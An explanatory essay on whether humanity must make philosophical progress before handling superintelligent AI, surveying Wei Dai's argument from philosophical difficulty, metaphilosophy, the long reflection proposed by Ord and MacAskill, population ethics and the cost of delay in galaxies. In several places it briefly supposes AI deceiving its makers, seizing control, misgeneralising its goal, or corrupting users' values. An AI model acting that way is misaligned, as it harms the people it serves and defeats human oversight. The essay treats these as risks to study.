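# Must philosophy advance before humanity can safely handle advanced AI, and could AI speed it up?

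## The question and the ideas behind it

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether humanity must make progress on some basic philosophical questions before it can safely handle very powerful AI. New technology keeps increasing people's power to change the future permanently, but questions that bear on how to use that power remain unsettled, including what is valuable, which beings are conscious, how to choose rationally when even the moral principles are uncertain, and what makes reasoning about these matters good or bad. Some writers conclude that the philosophy must come first. Others would build safe AI and leave the philosophy to wiser successors, or expect AI to make centuries of philosophical progress in a few years.

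The treatment of AI systems shows how such a question becomes practical. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle very fast AI progress, that companies will probably create vast numbers of these systems before anyone knows whether they are sentient. Even a complete science of sentience would leave some ethical questions open. If a digital being can branch into diverging copies, and its owner can restore it from stored data with its memories intact, what counts as its death? How much weight should the interests of several thousand near-identical copies have? Commercial pressures will also conflict, because customers will want companions that act as if they have feelings, while owners will gain from training their systems to deny having any. A legislature that writes property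 law under those conditions takes a position on these philosophical questions, even if it doesn't intend to.

### The main terms

Philosophical progress means getting closer to answers that are right, or that people would endorse on reflection, on questions that have no agreed method for answering them. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, introduce an interview with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill using the example of Immanuel Kant. Kant was among the earliest supporters of universal democracy and international cooperation, but he also held that women had no place in civil society, that illegitimate children deserved weaker legal protection, and that some races ranked above others in moral worth. Few philosophers would defend those last three views now. Their decline is plausibly progress, though the people who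 judge it so are the ones who hold the newer views. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today are also making moral errors. Such errors are easy to miss because acting on them produces no failed experiment, and people can discover them only through more moral reflection.

One common way to do that reflection is to seek reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Suppose a person believes that one should always act to save the most lives, but also feels sure that it would be wrong to kill one innocent bystander to save five. These beliefs conflict, so the person may add an exception to the principle, or may decide after more thought that the feeling about the bystander was a prejudice. The method does not guarantee agreement, because two careful people can start from different judgements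 and reach different conclusions.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it go well. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, would count metaphilosophy as solved once people understand philosophical reasoning as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning. Philosophy is far from that standard. A mathematician can write out a proof so explicitly that a computer can check every step, but nobody can do the same for an argument that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

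Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A chess program that beats every human player falls well short because it can only play chess. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) ranks the arrival of superintelligence as more important than that of the printing press or the steam engine, and closer in importance to the evolution of the human species.

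Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a failure in which developers train an AI to make humans smile, and it acquires a goal that it can satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A system could also be aligned with intentions that are unwise, and much of the dispute concerns this possibility.

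A corrigible AI accepts correction, instruction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, described something close to this before the term came into use. If his proposed system could no longer predict with confidence what humanity would want, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way. Such a design guards against some errors by the machine but does much less to prevent errors by the people who give it orders.

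Lock-in is an outcome that fixes values or institutions so firmly that correcting them later is impossible or very unlikely. It can happen gradually. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to make another twenty likely, then use the twenty to make another forty likely, until their rule has no foreseeable end. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, a society could pass the point of no return well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely, and perhaps before anyone intends to.

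### Three claims that people run together

"Philosophy must come first" can mean at least three things.

- (a) People must answer the important philosophical questions before anyone builds powerful AI.
- (b) People must answer them before anyone makes irreversible choices, with or without the help of AI.
- (c) People must have a sound way of answering them in place, and the answers themselves can come later.

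The three claims have quite different practical consequences for AI systems that may or may not be sentient. Under claim (a), people would have to find out what makes a being sentient before building anything that might qualify. Under claim (b), they could build such systems, provided that nobody wrote permanent rules about them, such as an unamendable constitution that makes every digital being somebody's property. Claim (c) is the least demanding, since it would require only that scientists, courts and legislatures have a reliable procedure for weighing the evidence and the power to change the rules when the evidence went against them.

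Dai lists five routes to a good outcome. One is to solve all the important problems ahead of time and program the solutions into the AI, which would fully satisfy claim (a). Another is to give the AI an understanding of philosophical reasoning and let it solve the problems on its own, which is a version of claim (c). MacAskill's proposal fits claim (b), because it calls for a long reflection in which humanity works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices.

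Under some assumptions, though, the weaker claims imply the strongest one. If building powerful AI is itself an irreversible choice, people must first settle whatever they need to settle before making irreversible choices. If a misaligned superintelligence took control, nobody else would have the chance to do philosophy and act on it. Aligned AI could have a similar effect more slowly, by starting the kind of entrenchment that MacAskill describes. Critics cited in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry also point out that removing nearly all risk of extinction would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to postpone until they had finished reflecting.

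Claim (c) can be made stricter in another way. In the discussion under his post, Dai observes that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably will not help much with it either, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. So the sound method would have to exist, or nearly exist, beforehand. A commenter who writes an AI alignment newsletter disagrees, arguing that the people overseeing a corrigible AI could work on metaphilosophy with it, and that the work should only be easier then than now. The commenter mainly wanted to establish what part of metaphilosophy is "likely to be necessary before we build powerful AI systems". The disagreement depends heavily on whether a system that is good at technical work will also be good at philosophy, which neither of them could check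 in 2019.

All three claims leave open how good the answers have to be. Another commenter suggested that philosophy good enough for a pretty good future might be fairly easy, but that the best possible future might require philosophy that is out of reach. Dai concedes there is a significant chance that humanity gets lucky here, but thinks we shouldn't rely on luck when the aim is to keep the risk of disaster low.

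### How the debate developed

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and only where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Its designers would not need the answers, but they would need to get the procedure right before switching it on. *Superintelligence 29*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises the last chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as arguing that many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for people or machines better equipped to answer them, whereas answers about AI safety are worth much more if they come early. In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill described the long reflection, in which humanity would reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and then perhaps ten billion people would spend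 10,000 years debating what is valuable before settling the stars. Dai argued in 2019 that a good long-term future appears to require getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that something could easily go wrong on every known route to doing so. According to the EA Forum entry, the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) placed the long reflection after existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low, and before any attempt to realise humanity's full potential. Forethought's work in 2025 brought the question much nearer to the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that AI able to do research could force a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. Forethought's essay on viatopia, a state of society from which a very good future is likely although nobody has yet chosen what that future will contain, proposed short pauses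 that people could use to decide on longer ones. In November 2026 Stefan Torges noted in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter that the reflection had shrunk in some accounts from 10,000 years to months, apparently because people now expect AI to do most of it.

Shortening the reflection to months also affects who does the thinking. In the 2018 version, the people who reflect also make the decisions, and they can draw on great intelligence and empirical knowledge. A reflection that lasts months can fit that description only if humans accept a great deal of thinking that they have not done themselves.

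### Four positions

One group wants people to delay irreversible steps, which for some includes building superintelligence, until they understand much better what is worth pursuing. A second would build safe AI first, because they see survival as the urgent problem, and leave the deeper questions to successors with more time and better minds. A third would let AI do the philosophy, either as an adviser to humans or through a hand-off, in which AI systems make the decision themselves. A fourth would improve human minds first, slowing AI down while genetic, medical or other technology makes people better able to answer the questions and control what they build.

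A person can combine these positions, and several of the writers above do. Forethought's scheme of short pauses, for instance, delays AI development partly to get advice from better AI than exists today. The summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 29* lists both cognitive enhancement and technical safety work as worth promoting. But time and effort are limited, and some steps rule out others, so the positions conflict over which steps should come first. One participant in that reading group thought a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction should slow all of science and wait for philosophy to catch up. Someone who expects philosophy to advance mainly through AI would think the same policy loses years of progress.

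### Why the order matters in 2026

Many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, and MacAskill finds that almost nobody has said what should come after it. James Tillman reports in Forethought's newsletter that some recent models keep improving on a task when they use far more computation on it than they did in training. He also reports that OpenAI has had roughly 10,000 AI agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow. Tillman thinks such gains come most easily in fields like mathematics and hacking, where a system can recognise partial progress.

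Philosophy offers little of that kind of feedback. In the same Forethought newsletter, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that conceptual research on alignment, the work of understanding what developers should be aiming for, is harder to automate than experimental work because no verifiable signal shows what counts as progress. Dai expected in 2019 that developers might also neglect philosophical ability because customers pay more for technical ability. Forethought later interviewed him on whether the wisdom of the most advanced systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. With such a lag, people would be able to make permanent choices some time before AI could give them much help in choosing.

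People would also have less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, without a matching speedup in human thought or political institutions. They ask the reader to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 with all the same inventions, including the atomic bomb, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

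## The argument that hard philosophical questions stand in the way

Most arguments about the dangers of AI concern systems that do something their designers did not intend. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai argues that hard philosophical problems would make a good future difficult to reach even if everything else about the AI went well. He had been making this case since the early days of AI safety work, without much success by his own account, and he reposted it in 2019 after it was left out of a list of arguments for doing such work. The argument has three premises.

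1. A good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard to answer.
2. There are only a few known ways for a world with powerful AI to arrive at those answers. Dai counts five.
3. Human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating make it likely that something will go wrong on each of them.

Dai concludes that the target people have to hit with AI is even smaller than it would otherwise appear, though he does not say that disaster is certain. A good outcome needs only one of the five routes to work. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of success, at least one would succeed about 67 percent of the time. The argument therefore depends on the routes tending to fail together. Most of Dai's reasons suggest that they would, since a developer who fears losing a race has less time for philosophy and also less interest in a pause.

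### The questions and the cost of a wrong answer

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists problems he has tried to bring to other people's attention. The philosophical ones include decision theory, metaethics, metaphilosophy and the possibility of influencing universes much larger than our own. Moral status and population ethics, which concern who counts and how much, belong with them.

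Dai's example of a question about moral status is whether moral concern should extend to insects and to reinforcement learning algorithms, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. If such programs can suffer, and a civilisation runs trillions of them as cheap labour, most of the suffering in history could occur in an economy that its owners consider a success. The opposite error would be to give a large share of resources to systems that experience nothing.

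Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. In a standard puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to whatever is already in the opaque one, yet people who take only the opaque box almost always leave much richer. Advanced AI systems could face choices like this often, because a rival that can inspect or copy a system's code can predict what it will do. A system with the wrong decision theory might give in to threats that nobody would bother making to a system that reliably refused. A civilisation could lose much of what it owns this way even if its AI understood its values perfectly.

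Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about. Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes, and anti-realists deny this. If the realists are right, a civilisation could satisfy everyone's preferences and still be badly mistaken about what matters. But if there are no such facts, people who ask a powerful AI to discover the moral truth may mistake an arbitrary output for a discovery. Dai also worries that "morality is scary", because he thinks human morality often results from status games that amplify random aspects of what people value, sometimes with frightening consequences.

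The question of larger universes comes from Dai's post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. "Astronomical waste" usually means the value lost when a civilisation leaves the reachable stars unused or uses them badly. Dai considers whether even more is at stake because people could affect vastly larger universes, which might be possible if, for example, our universe is a simulation running on a computer in a bigger one. If there is one chance in a million of affecting a universe where a trillion times as much is at stake, a simple expected-value calculation makes that prospect a million times as important as everything here. Decision theorists have not settled whether tiny chances of enormous payoffs should govern anyone's choices. Infinite universes are harder still for simple calculations, because adding a finite number of happy lives to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged. Dai allows that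 influencing larger universes may be impossible or not worthwhile, in which case people would lose nothing by never solving the problem.

### A worked example from population ethics

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose a civilisation can create 100 billion lives, each with a welfare of 0.5, on a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, so these lives are worth 100 billion × 0.5, or +50 billion. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, which is subtracted from each life's welfare before summing. With a threshold of 1, the same lives are worth 100 billion × (0.5 − 1), or −50 billion. People who hold these two views can agree on every fact about how the 100 billion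 live and still disagree about whether creating them made the world better or worse.

Now suppose that the same resources could support 10 billion lives at a welfare of 3.

| Option | Total view | Critical-level view (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion lives at 0.5 | +50 billion | −50 billion |
| 10 billion lives at 3 | +30 billion | +20 billion |

The larger population is better by 20 billion on the total view, but worse by 70 billion on the critical-level view. A civilisation whose AI worked properly and obeyed instructions could still fill a galaxy with the first kind of settlement. If the critical-level view is correct, that future would be worse than an empty one, and every new planet would make it worse.

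Both theories have consequences that many people find unacceptable. The total view implies that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. With a threshold of 1, the critical-level view implies that creating 10 billion people with lives at −1, which are bad for the people who live them, is better than creating the 100 billion people whose lives are mildly good. The first population scores −20 billion and the second −50 billion.

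Weighting the two views by credence does not remove the problem. Someone who gives the total view 60 percent credence and the critical-level view 40 percent would value the 100 billion lives at +10 billion on average. Swapping those percentages would give −10 billion, so a modest change in confidence reverses the decision. The calculation also assumes that a unit of value on one theory equals a unit on the other, which philosophers dispute.

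### Why philosophy is slow

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which Dai also posted in February 2019, explains what he thinks people are doing when they work on such questions. He says they are confused because they lack an established method, and he compares this to distributional shift in machine learning, where a system trained on one kind of data tends to give nearly random answers to very different inputs. People can sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused, and stop applying their habits. Dai thinks philosophical reasoning then lets them extend their views in a principled way.

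Dai suspects that this ability may even be a fully general method of solving problems, but a painfully slow one. A person can spend a lifetime on a philosophical problem with little chance of reaching justified confidence, and humanity has worked on some for thousands of years without a final answer. In mathematics, a proof settles a dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws. Dai thinks there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument that would settle every philosophical dispute.

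He illustrates this with a theoretical computer that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints an answer and halts, but Schmidhuber's version can edit what it has printed. It counts as having solved a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the last version is correct, even if it never halts. Someone watching it knows that the right answer will appear eventually, but cannot tell whether the current answer is final. Similarly, a philosopher who has held a view for twenty years has no guarantee that the next argument won't overturn it.

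Dai thinks people should use the method to find faster ones, because it is slow. They did this when they used philosophy to work out how to investigate nature and then left most questions about nature to scientists. Metaphilosophy would apply the same step to philosophy itself.

One commenter on the post rejected the claim that philosophy solves problems in general, arguing that philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out parts small enough for some science to answer, but very bad at answering anything themselves. This view fits much of the history of physics and logic, but it does not help much with the population example, because no science can find out whether the threshold is 0 or 1.

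### Programming the philosophy into AI

The most direct of Dai's five routes is to solve all the important problems in advance. People would have to finish before AI arrives and know that they had finished. Dai's own career gives some reason to doubt that they could. In his 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he recalls taking up decision theory at about 25. He and others made some progress, but a full solution turned out to be "pretty hard". He had earlier worked on how to reason about one's place in the world when there may be copies of oneself, with much the same result.

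Solving metaphilosophy and programming the solution into an AI would replace a long list of problems with one, because an AI with a good enough grasp of philosophical reasoning could work through the list itself. But by 2023 Dai reported that he was making little progress on his own and that virtually nobody else was interested. He described the positions of four unnamed people he knew, which did not reassure him. One expected the first developer of human-level AI to gain a large lead, quickly create computer emulations of human minds, and leave the philosophy to the emulations. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it. The third kept the subject in the back of their mind while working on other things, and the fourth considered it important and neglected but thought they were better suited to alignment.

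The remaining technical route is to have AI learn philosophy from people, either by imitating them or by running simulations of them. To explain why imitation is difficult, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and learning, which changes a hidden mental state that affects how people do the other two. Developers could plausibly train a model to evaluate arguments, since people leave many records of which ones they find convincing. The other two activities are much harder to capture, because truly new philosophical ideas are rare, leaving little data on how people produce them, and nobody can directly observe the change in the thinker's mind. An AI could search for the arguments its learned evaluator rates highest. Dai thinks this has some chance of working, but he sees no basis for confidence that it would keep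 working over the long run.

Simulated people would keep all three activities, including the hidden state. Dai imagines a group of leading AI researchers, philosophers and others in a safe environment, with no time pressure and the option of delegating to other reasoning processes. He does not think this would be hugely difficult to specify, although someone would have to work out the right rules for how the members interact. On his account, this looks like the most promising technical route. It would require accurate simulations of human minds and a developer far enough ahead of its competitors to wait for the results.

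### Relying on people to keep thinking

Dai's last two routes came from other people and, he says, made him slightly more optimistic. One is a long reflection, which would begin when everyone agreed to stop technological progress, some time after AI but before space colonisation. Dai thinks the philosophy is fairly likely to take at least a hundred years, which he considers not very different strategically from a million.

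Getting everyone to agree to a pause would be hard, and Dai also worries about the reasons people give for one. Most campaigners for a pause argue that AI might deceive its makers or seize control. If researchers quickly solved that problem, or found a solution that looked good enough to decision-makers, the case for a pause would collapse before anyone had made progress on the philosophy. Dai therefore thinks even successful alignment work could do harm. In a later discussion on the EA Forum, Dai suggested planning for more than one pause. The first would establish a precedent and the mechanisms for pausing, and if it lasted until developers could build aligned AI with philosophical and strategic competence, later pauses would be much easier.

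The people doing the reflecting could also go wrong. Dai uses the term "human safety problems" for the ways human values and judgement can fail under conditions unlike those that shaped them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he observes that machine-learning systems cope badly with inputs unlike their training data and with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to produce errors, such as a photograph with a few pixels altered so that a program mislabels it. He sees no reason to expect the way people judge what is valuable to be free of similar faults. The first neglected problem is that an AI sincerely trying to help could set off these faults by accident, for example by searching for the argument its user finds most compelling. The second is that someone could deliberately use AI to corrupt other people's values for their own ends.

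These problems are most serious for the last route, which relies on AI that is corrigible to its users. Some users would care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would protect them and obtain a fair share of the universe for them until they had found the answers. For this to produce a mostly good future, enough users must care, and ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai points out that if competing companies sell AI that obeys its customers, each customer has to be cautious as well as thoughtful. If AI obeys the companies instead, a few people gain tremendous power, which could corrupt them too. A cautious AI might try to avoid mistakes by asking its user about everything it is unsure of, but the questions could change the user's values. Rohin Shah, who wrote the AI alignment newsletter, was still most hopeful about this route.

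Dai thinks corruption is a greater threat with corrigible AI than on the technical routes. An AI that understood philosophical reasoning, or that took its goals from idealised humans in a protected setting, could notice that its user had gone wrong and perhaps reverse the damage. But a corrigible AI would keep obeying the user it had corrupted. Dai adds that the corruption would probably remain even if developers later switched to a better design.

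AI is not the only cause of the problem. Shah asked Dai what he would expect if nobody ever built AI but other technology kept advancing. Dai replied that moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up, but that he would still be quite concerned.

### Why metaphilosophy is hard to delegate

Dai doubts that an AI that is poor at philosophy could work out metaphilosophy for people, because metaphilosophy is a branch of philosophy. He allows that AI might, with luck, develop philosophical ability as humans did, for reasons nobody understands. But if it has not done so by the time it reaches human level, people will have no fallback.

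Dai asks how anyone would know whether AI that seemed to be helping was leading them astray, since no experiment would expose the wrong threshold in population ethics. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a check that does not depend on experiments. Researchers would build a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and compare their conclusions with one another and with human reasoning that the models had not seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could choose actions that most of the models considered acceptable. Dai thought this might work but was much riskier than understanding the reasoning or protecting the people who do it. All the models could share a blind spot, because there may be whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has discovered and so nobody would think to test.

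A commenter on the 2023 post suggested a different way around the circle. Programmers use an early version of a compiler, the software that turns their code into something a machine can run, to build the next version. Similarly, people could use a rough theory of good reasoning to improve their philosophy, then use the better philosophy to improve the theory. The comparison is encouraging, but programmers can run a new compiler and see whether its output works. Few tests of that kind exist for a theory of reasoning, so people would have to judge each new version mostly by the standards of the previous one.

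Dai wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, because he thinks people do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise good philosophy. His evidence is that many professional philosophers favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Those philosophers would reply that taking both is correct, so the example persuades only people who already agree with him. It still illustrates the difficulty, because the two sides have no accepted way to find out which of them reasons badly.

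### Whether the list of routes is complete

The commenter Shmi, whose field is physics, at first dismissed the post as "another argument from lack of imagination". Outside a mathematical proof, being able to think of only a few ways to do something does not show that there are no others. Dai answered that he had never claimed his list was complete. He had described the routes that he and others had come up with, and in a later post he had asked what else might be possible. He argued that if people have worked on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult, that is useful evidence that the problem is hard.

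Shmi accepted that it was some evidence, especially when the people involved had already solved related problems. Physicists in the 1950s and 1960s expected to fit gravity into quantum theory after their successes with other forces, but half a century later they had made very little progress. Shmi also gave a counterexample. A mathematical difficulty called the Landau pole, where the calculated strength of an interaction becomes infinite, led Soviet physicists to reject a whole approach for years. Others found ways to work around it, and the resulting theory of light and matter became the most precise in physics, although Shmi still considers it mathematically inconsistent. Shmi suspected that AI alignment could similarly make adequate progress without resolving all the philosophy.

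One commenter thought that AI might make hard philosophical problems much easier, as computer tournaments between simple strategies had clarified how cooperation can arise. Another proposed that people refuse to settle philosophical questions irreversibly and let different communities try different answers at different times. That would avoid the worst errors but leave enormous opportunities unused.

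The list has grown before and may well grow again, so the objection weakens the second premise. But the newer suggestions still need widespread restraint or philosophically capable AI, and Dai already considers both hard to get. His appeal to past failure is weaker for metaphilosophy than for decision theory, because failure by a handful of people is weak evidence that a problem is intrinsically difficult. Many people have worked on decision theory, but his 2023 post says that almost nobody works on metaphilosophy and that he is not sure how hard it is.

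### Whether metaphilosophy is too broad to study

One explanation for the lack of interest in metaphilosophy is that it is badly defined. A commenter named Connor wrote that it is "so hopelessly broad that you kinda reach it by definition" by thinking hard enough about anything, which he took as a sign of confusion. He argued that people reason badly over long abstract arguments unless they have regular contact with reality, and he expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. He also doubted that philosophy has a correct method, and thought regulation and technical safety were more urgent because everyone might soon be dead.

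Dai asked which philosophical questions this practical work would clarify, and for examples of past success. Connor replied that running a company had taught him a lot about making decisions and about his own values. That is plausible, but such experience gives little guidance on population ethics, where a civilisation could act on the wrong theory for a million years without any visible failure. On urgency, Dai said extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and he was somewhat more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by narrowly aligned superintelligence. He also regarded metaphilosophy as the AI-related topic he could study with the least risk of doing harm.

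He accepted that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and wished more people would study the possibility. Another commenter argued that this would make the work more pressing, because if there is no right method for an AI to discover, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating to something smarter than themselves.

AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* defines philosophical reasoning more narrowly, as the mental procedures that produce valid ways of dividing a system or a body of data into parts. A good division gives a compact and comprehensive set of concepts for some field. Once philosophers have drawn the boundaries of physics, for instance, a physicist rarely needs to think about economics. The definition is specific enough that someone could try to write the procedures down formally, which answers part of Connor's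 complaint. It works better for questions about how to describe the world than for questions about what to value. Two people could divide up the facts about 100 billion lives in the same way and still disagree about whether those lives should exist.

In June 2026 Fin Moorhouse of Forethought interviewed Dai about, among other things, whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI to answer crucial questions about the long-run future. Moorhouse also asked whether a good future requires people to converge on the same philosophical answers, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions are enough, Dai's first premise is too strong, because communities with different views could each use their own share of resources and correct their mistakes as they went. But a commenter had noted in 2019 that everyone might be horrified by what somebody else was doing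 with their share. The institutions would need a rule, for example, about whether followers of the critical-level view could intervene when their neighbours created 100 billion lives at 0.5.

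## The long reflection: thinking before irreversible choices

Ord and MacAskill have developed the long reflection, one of the routes on Dai's list, into a strategy for humanity as a whole. People would first reach existential security, then reflect, and only then act on their conclusions.

### Why safety comes first

Ord defines an existential risk as anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse it can't recover from, or a permanent dystopia. *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes *The Precipice* at length, includes his arithmetic. At a risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent and then to 0.81 percent, they would have a better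 than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore wants people to treat risk as a fixed budget and spread it thinly over the whole future, but he does not require them to eliminate it.

Even a small risk of catastrophe per century adds up over a long pause. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so a catastrophe would probably interrupt the reflection. To keep the total risk over 10,000 years below 1 percent, people would first have to reduce the risk to about 0.01 percent per century. For a million-year pause, they would have to reduce it to about 0.0001 percent per century.

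Ord thinks people can work on immediate dangers and lasting safeguards at the same time. Some of that work stays useful, because an institution that manages this century's risks can also manage the next century's. He adds that the number of new dangers people can invent may be limited.

### What would wait and what would continue

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of the period. MacAskill hoped that people with very different values could support it, because it would keep their options open. Nobody would commit humanity to one moral theory, or even to one method of settling moral questions. People would do things that look good on almost any moral view, such as becoming more intelligent and empathetic, learning more about the world and cooperating better.

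He allowed that they might never agree. In that case, some parts of civilisation could pursue art and ordinary flourishing while others pursued pure bliss. He also considered dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and letting them trade. He thought this would turn out pretty well, although many of them might miss the correct answer, if there is one. If well-informed people still disagreed after vast amounts of time, he would doubt more that a correct answer exists.

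In a second 2018 interview, with the podcast host Lucas Perry, MacAskill imagined that people had learned to control AI and had obedient systems running the economy. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism, he said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell those systems to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred AI that offered arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements or handed them over very gradually.

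Dai had long wondered whether the reflection was meant to come before or after superintelligence. Ord answered him in August 2026, in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026). He had envisaged it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. One of his reasons was that nobody has to risk creating superintelligence at all. In an ideally managed world, he wrote, people would develop many narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica.

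MacAskill's remarks to Perry don't fit that account well. Perry summarised the sequence as solving the control problem on the way to human-level AI and perhaps superintelligence, then reflecting. MacAskill agreed that "the million years of philosophy" came next. The name "long reflection" has therefore probably covered two proposals, one in which people need to prevent superintelligence before they start reflecting and another in which they need to have made it safe.

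Ord also said that critics had exaggerated how much would stop. He would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity throughout the galaxy. People would hold off on each one until they were sure its risk was low, found the risk unavoidable, or worked out a safer version. They could then adopt the ones they judged worthwhile, even if the reflection was unfinished. Science would continue, and Ord counts it as part of the reflection, because people need to know what they can achieve and what drawbacks each path would have.

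He does not want a formal structure either. His model is the last three thousand years, in which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society brought dramatic moral improvement without anyone running the process, often when very few people were free to think about these questions. He would remove the traps and let the process continue, and he fears that attempts to formalise it could get people stuck. Matthew Adelstein's *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan. Adelstein wants something similar, but thinks it untenable to freeze progress for 1,000 years while people think.

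### How long it would last

Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from a century to a million years or more. Several appear in the EA Forum entry on the topic, including one from the 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre.

| Author | Where | Proposed length |
|---|---|---|
| Dai | Discussion of his 2019 post | Fairly likely at least a hundred years |
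| Ord | *The Precipice*, 2020 | Centuries or more |
| Ord | Discussion with Dai, August 2026 | Ideally thousands of years |
| MacAskill | Interview with Wiblin and Harris, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
| Global Priorities Institute | Research agenda, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Dai | *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
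| MacAskill | Interview with Perry, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years |

None of these figures is based on an estimate of how much philosophy there is to do. MacAskill reasons from proportion, comparing humanity to a person who thinks for a while before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection is equivalent to seven hours in an 80-year life, and a million years to about a month. The estimates are not independent, since Dai believes he got "thousands or millions" from MacAskill. Ord's preference for thousands of years has slightly more support, because he can point to what people achieved in the last three thousand. He has also calculated that humanity could wait for millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

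### The cost of waiting in galaxies

That calculation depends on the expansion of space. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 neighbouring galaxies, but everything beyond them is receding, and the expansion is accelerating. A signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

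Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks proportionally about three times as fast, by 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, and says that about three galaxies become unreachable each year. The shares below use the unrounded rate and the galaxy counts use Ord's three a year, so they differ slightly. The last column compares each loss with avoiding one percentage point of existential risk.

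| Delay | Share of reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost | One percentage point is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.02% | 3 million | 50 |

The comparison assumes that the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies people can reach. If a pause raises the chance of a good future by one percentage point, it adds 1 percent of the greatest value the future could have. A 10,000-year delay loses at most 0.0002 percent of that value. The loss would equal the gain only after a delay of about 50 million years. If the chance of success started at 50 percent, raising it to 51 percent would justify waiting nearly 100 million years, because the lost galaxies would have been worth something in only about half of the possible futures.

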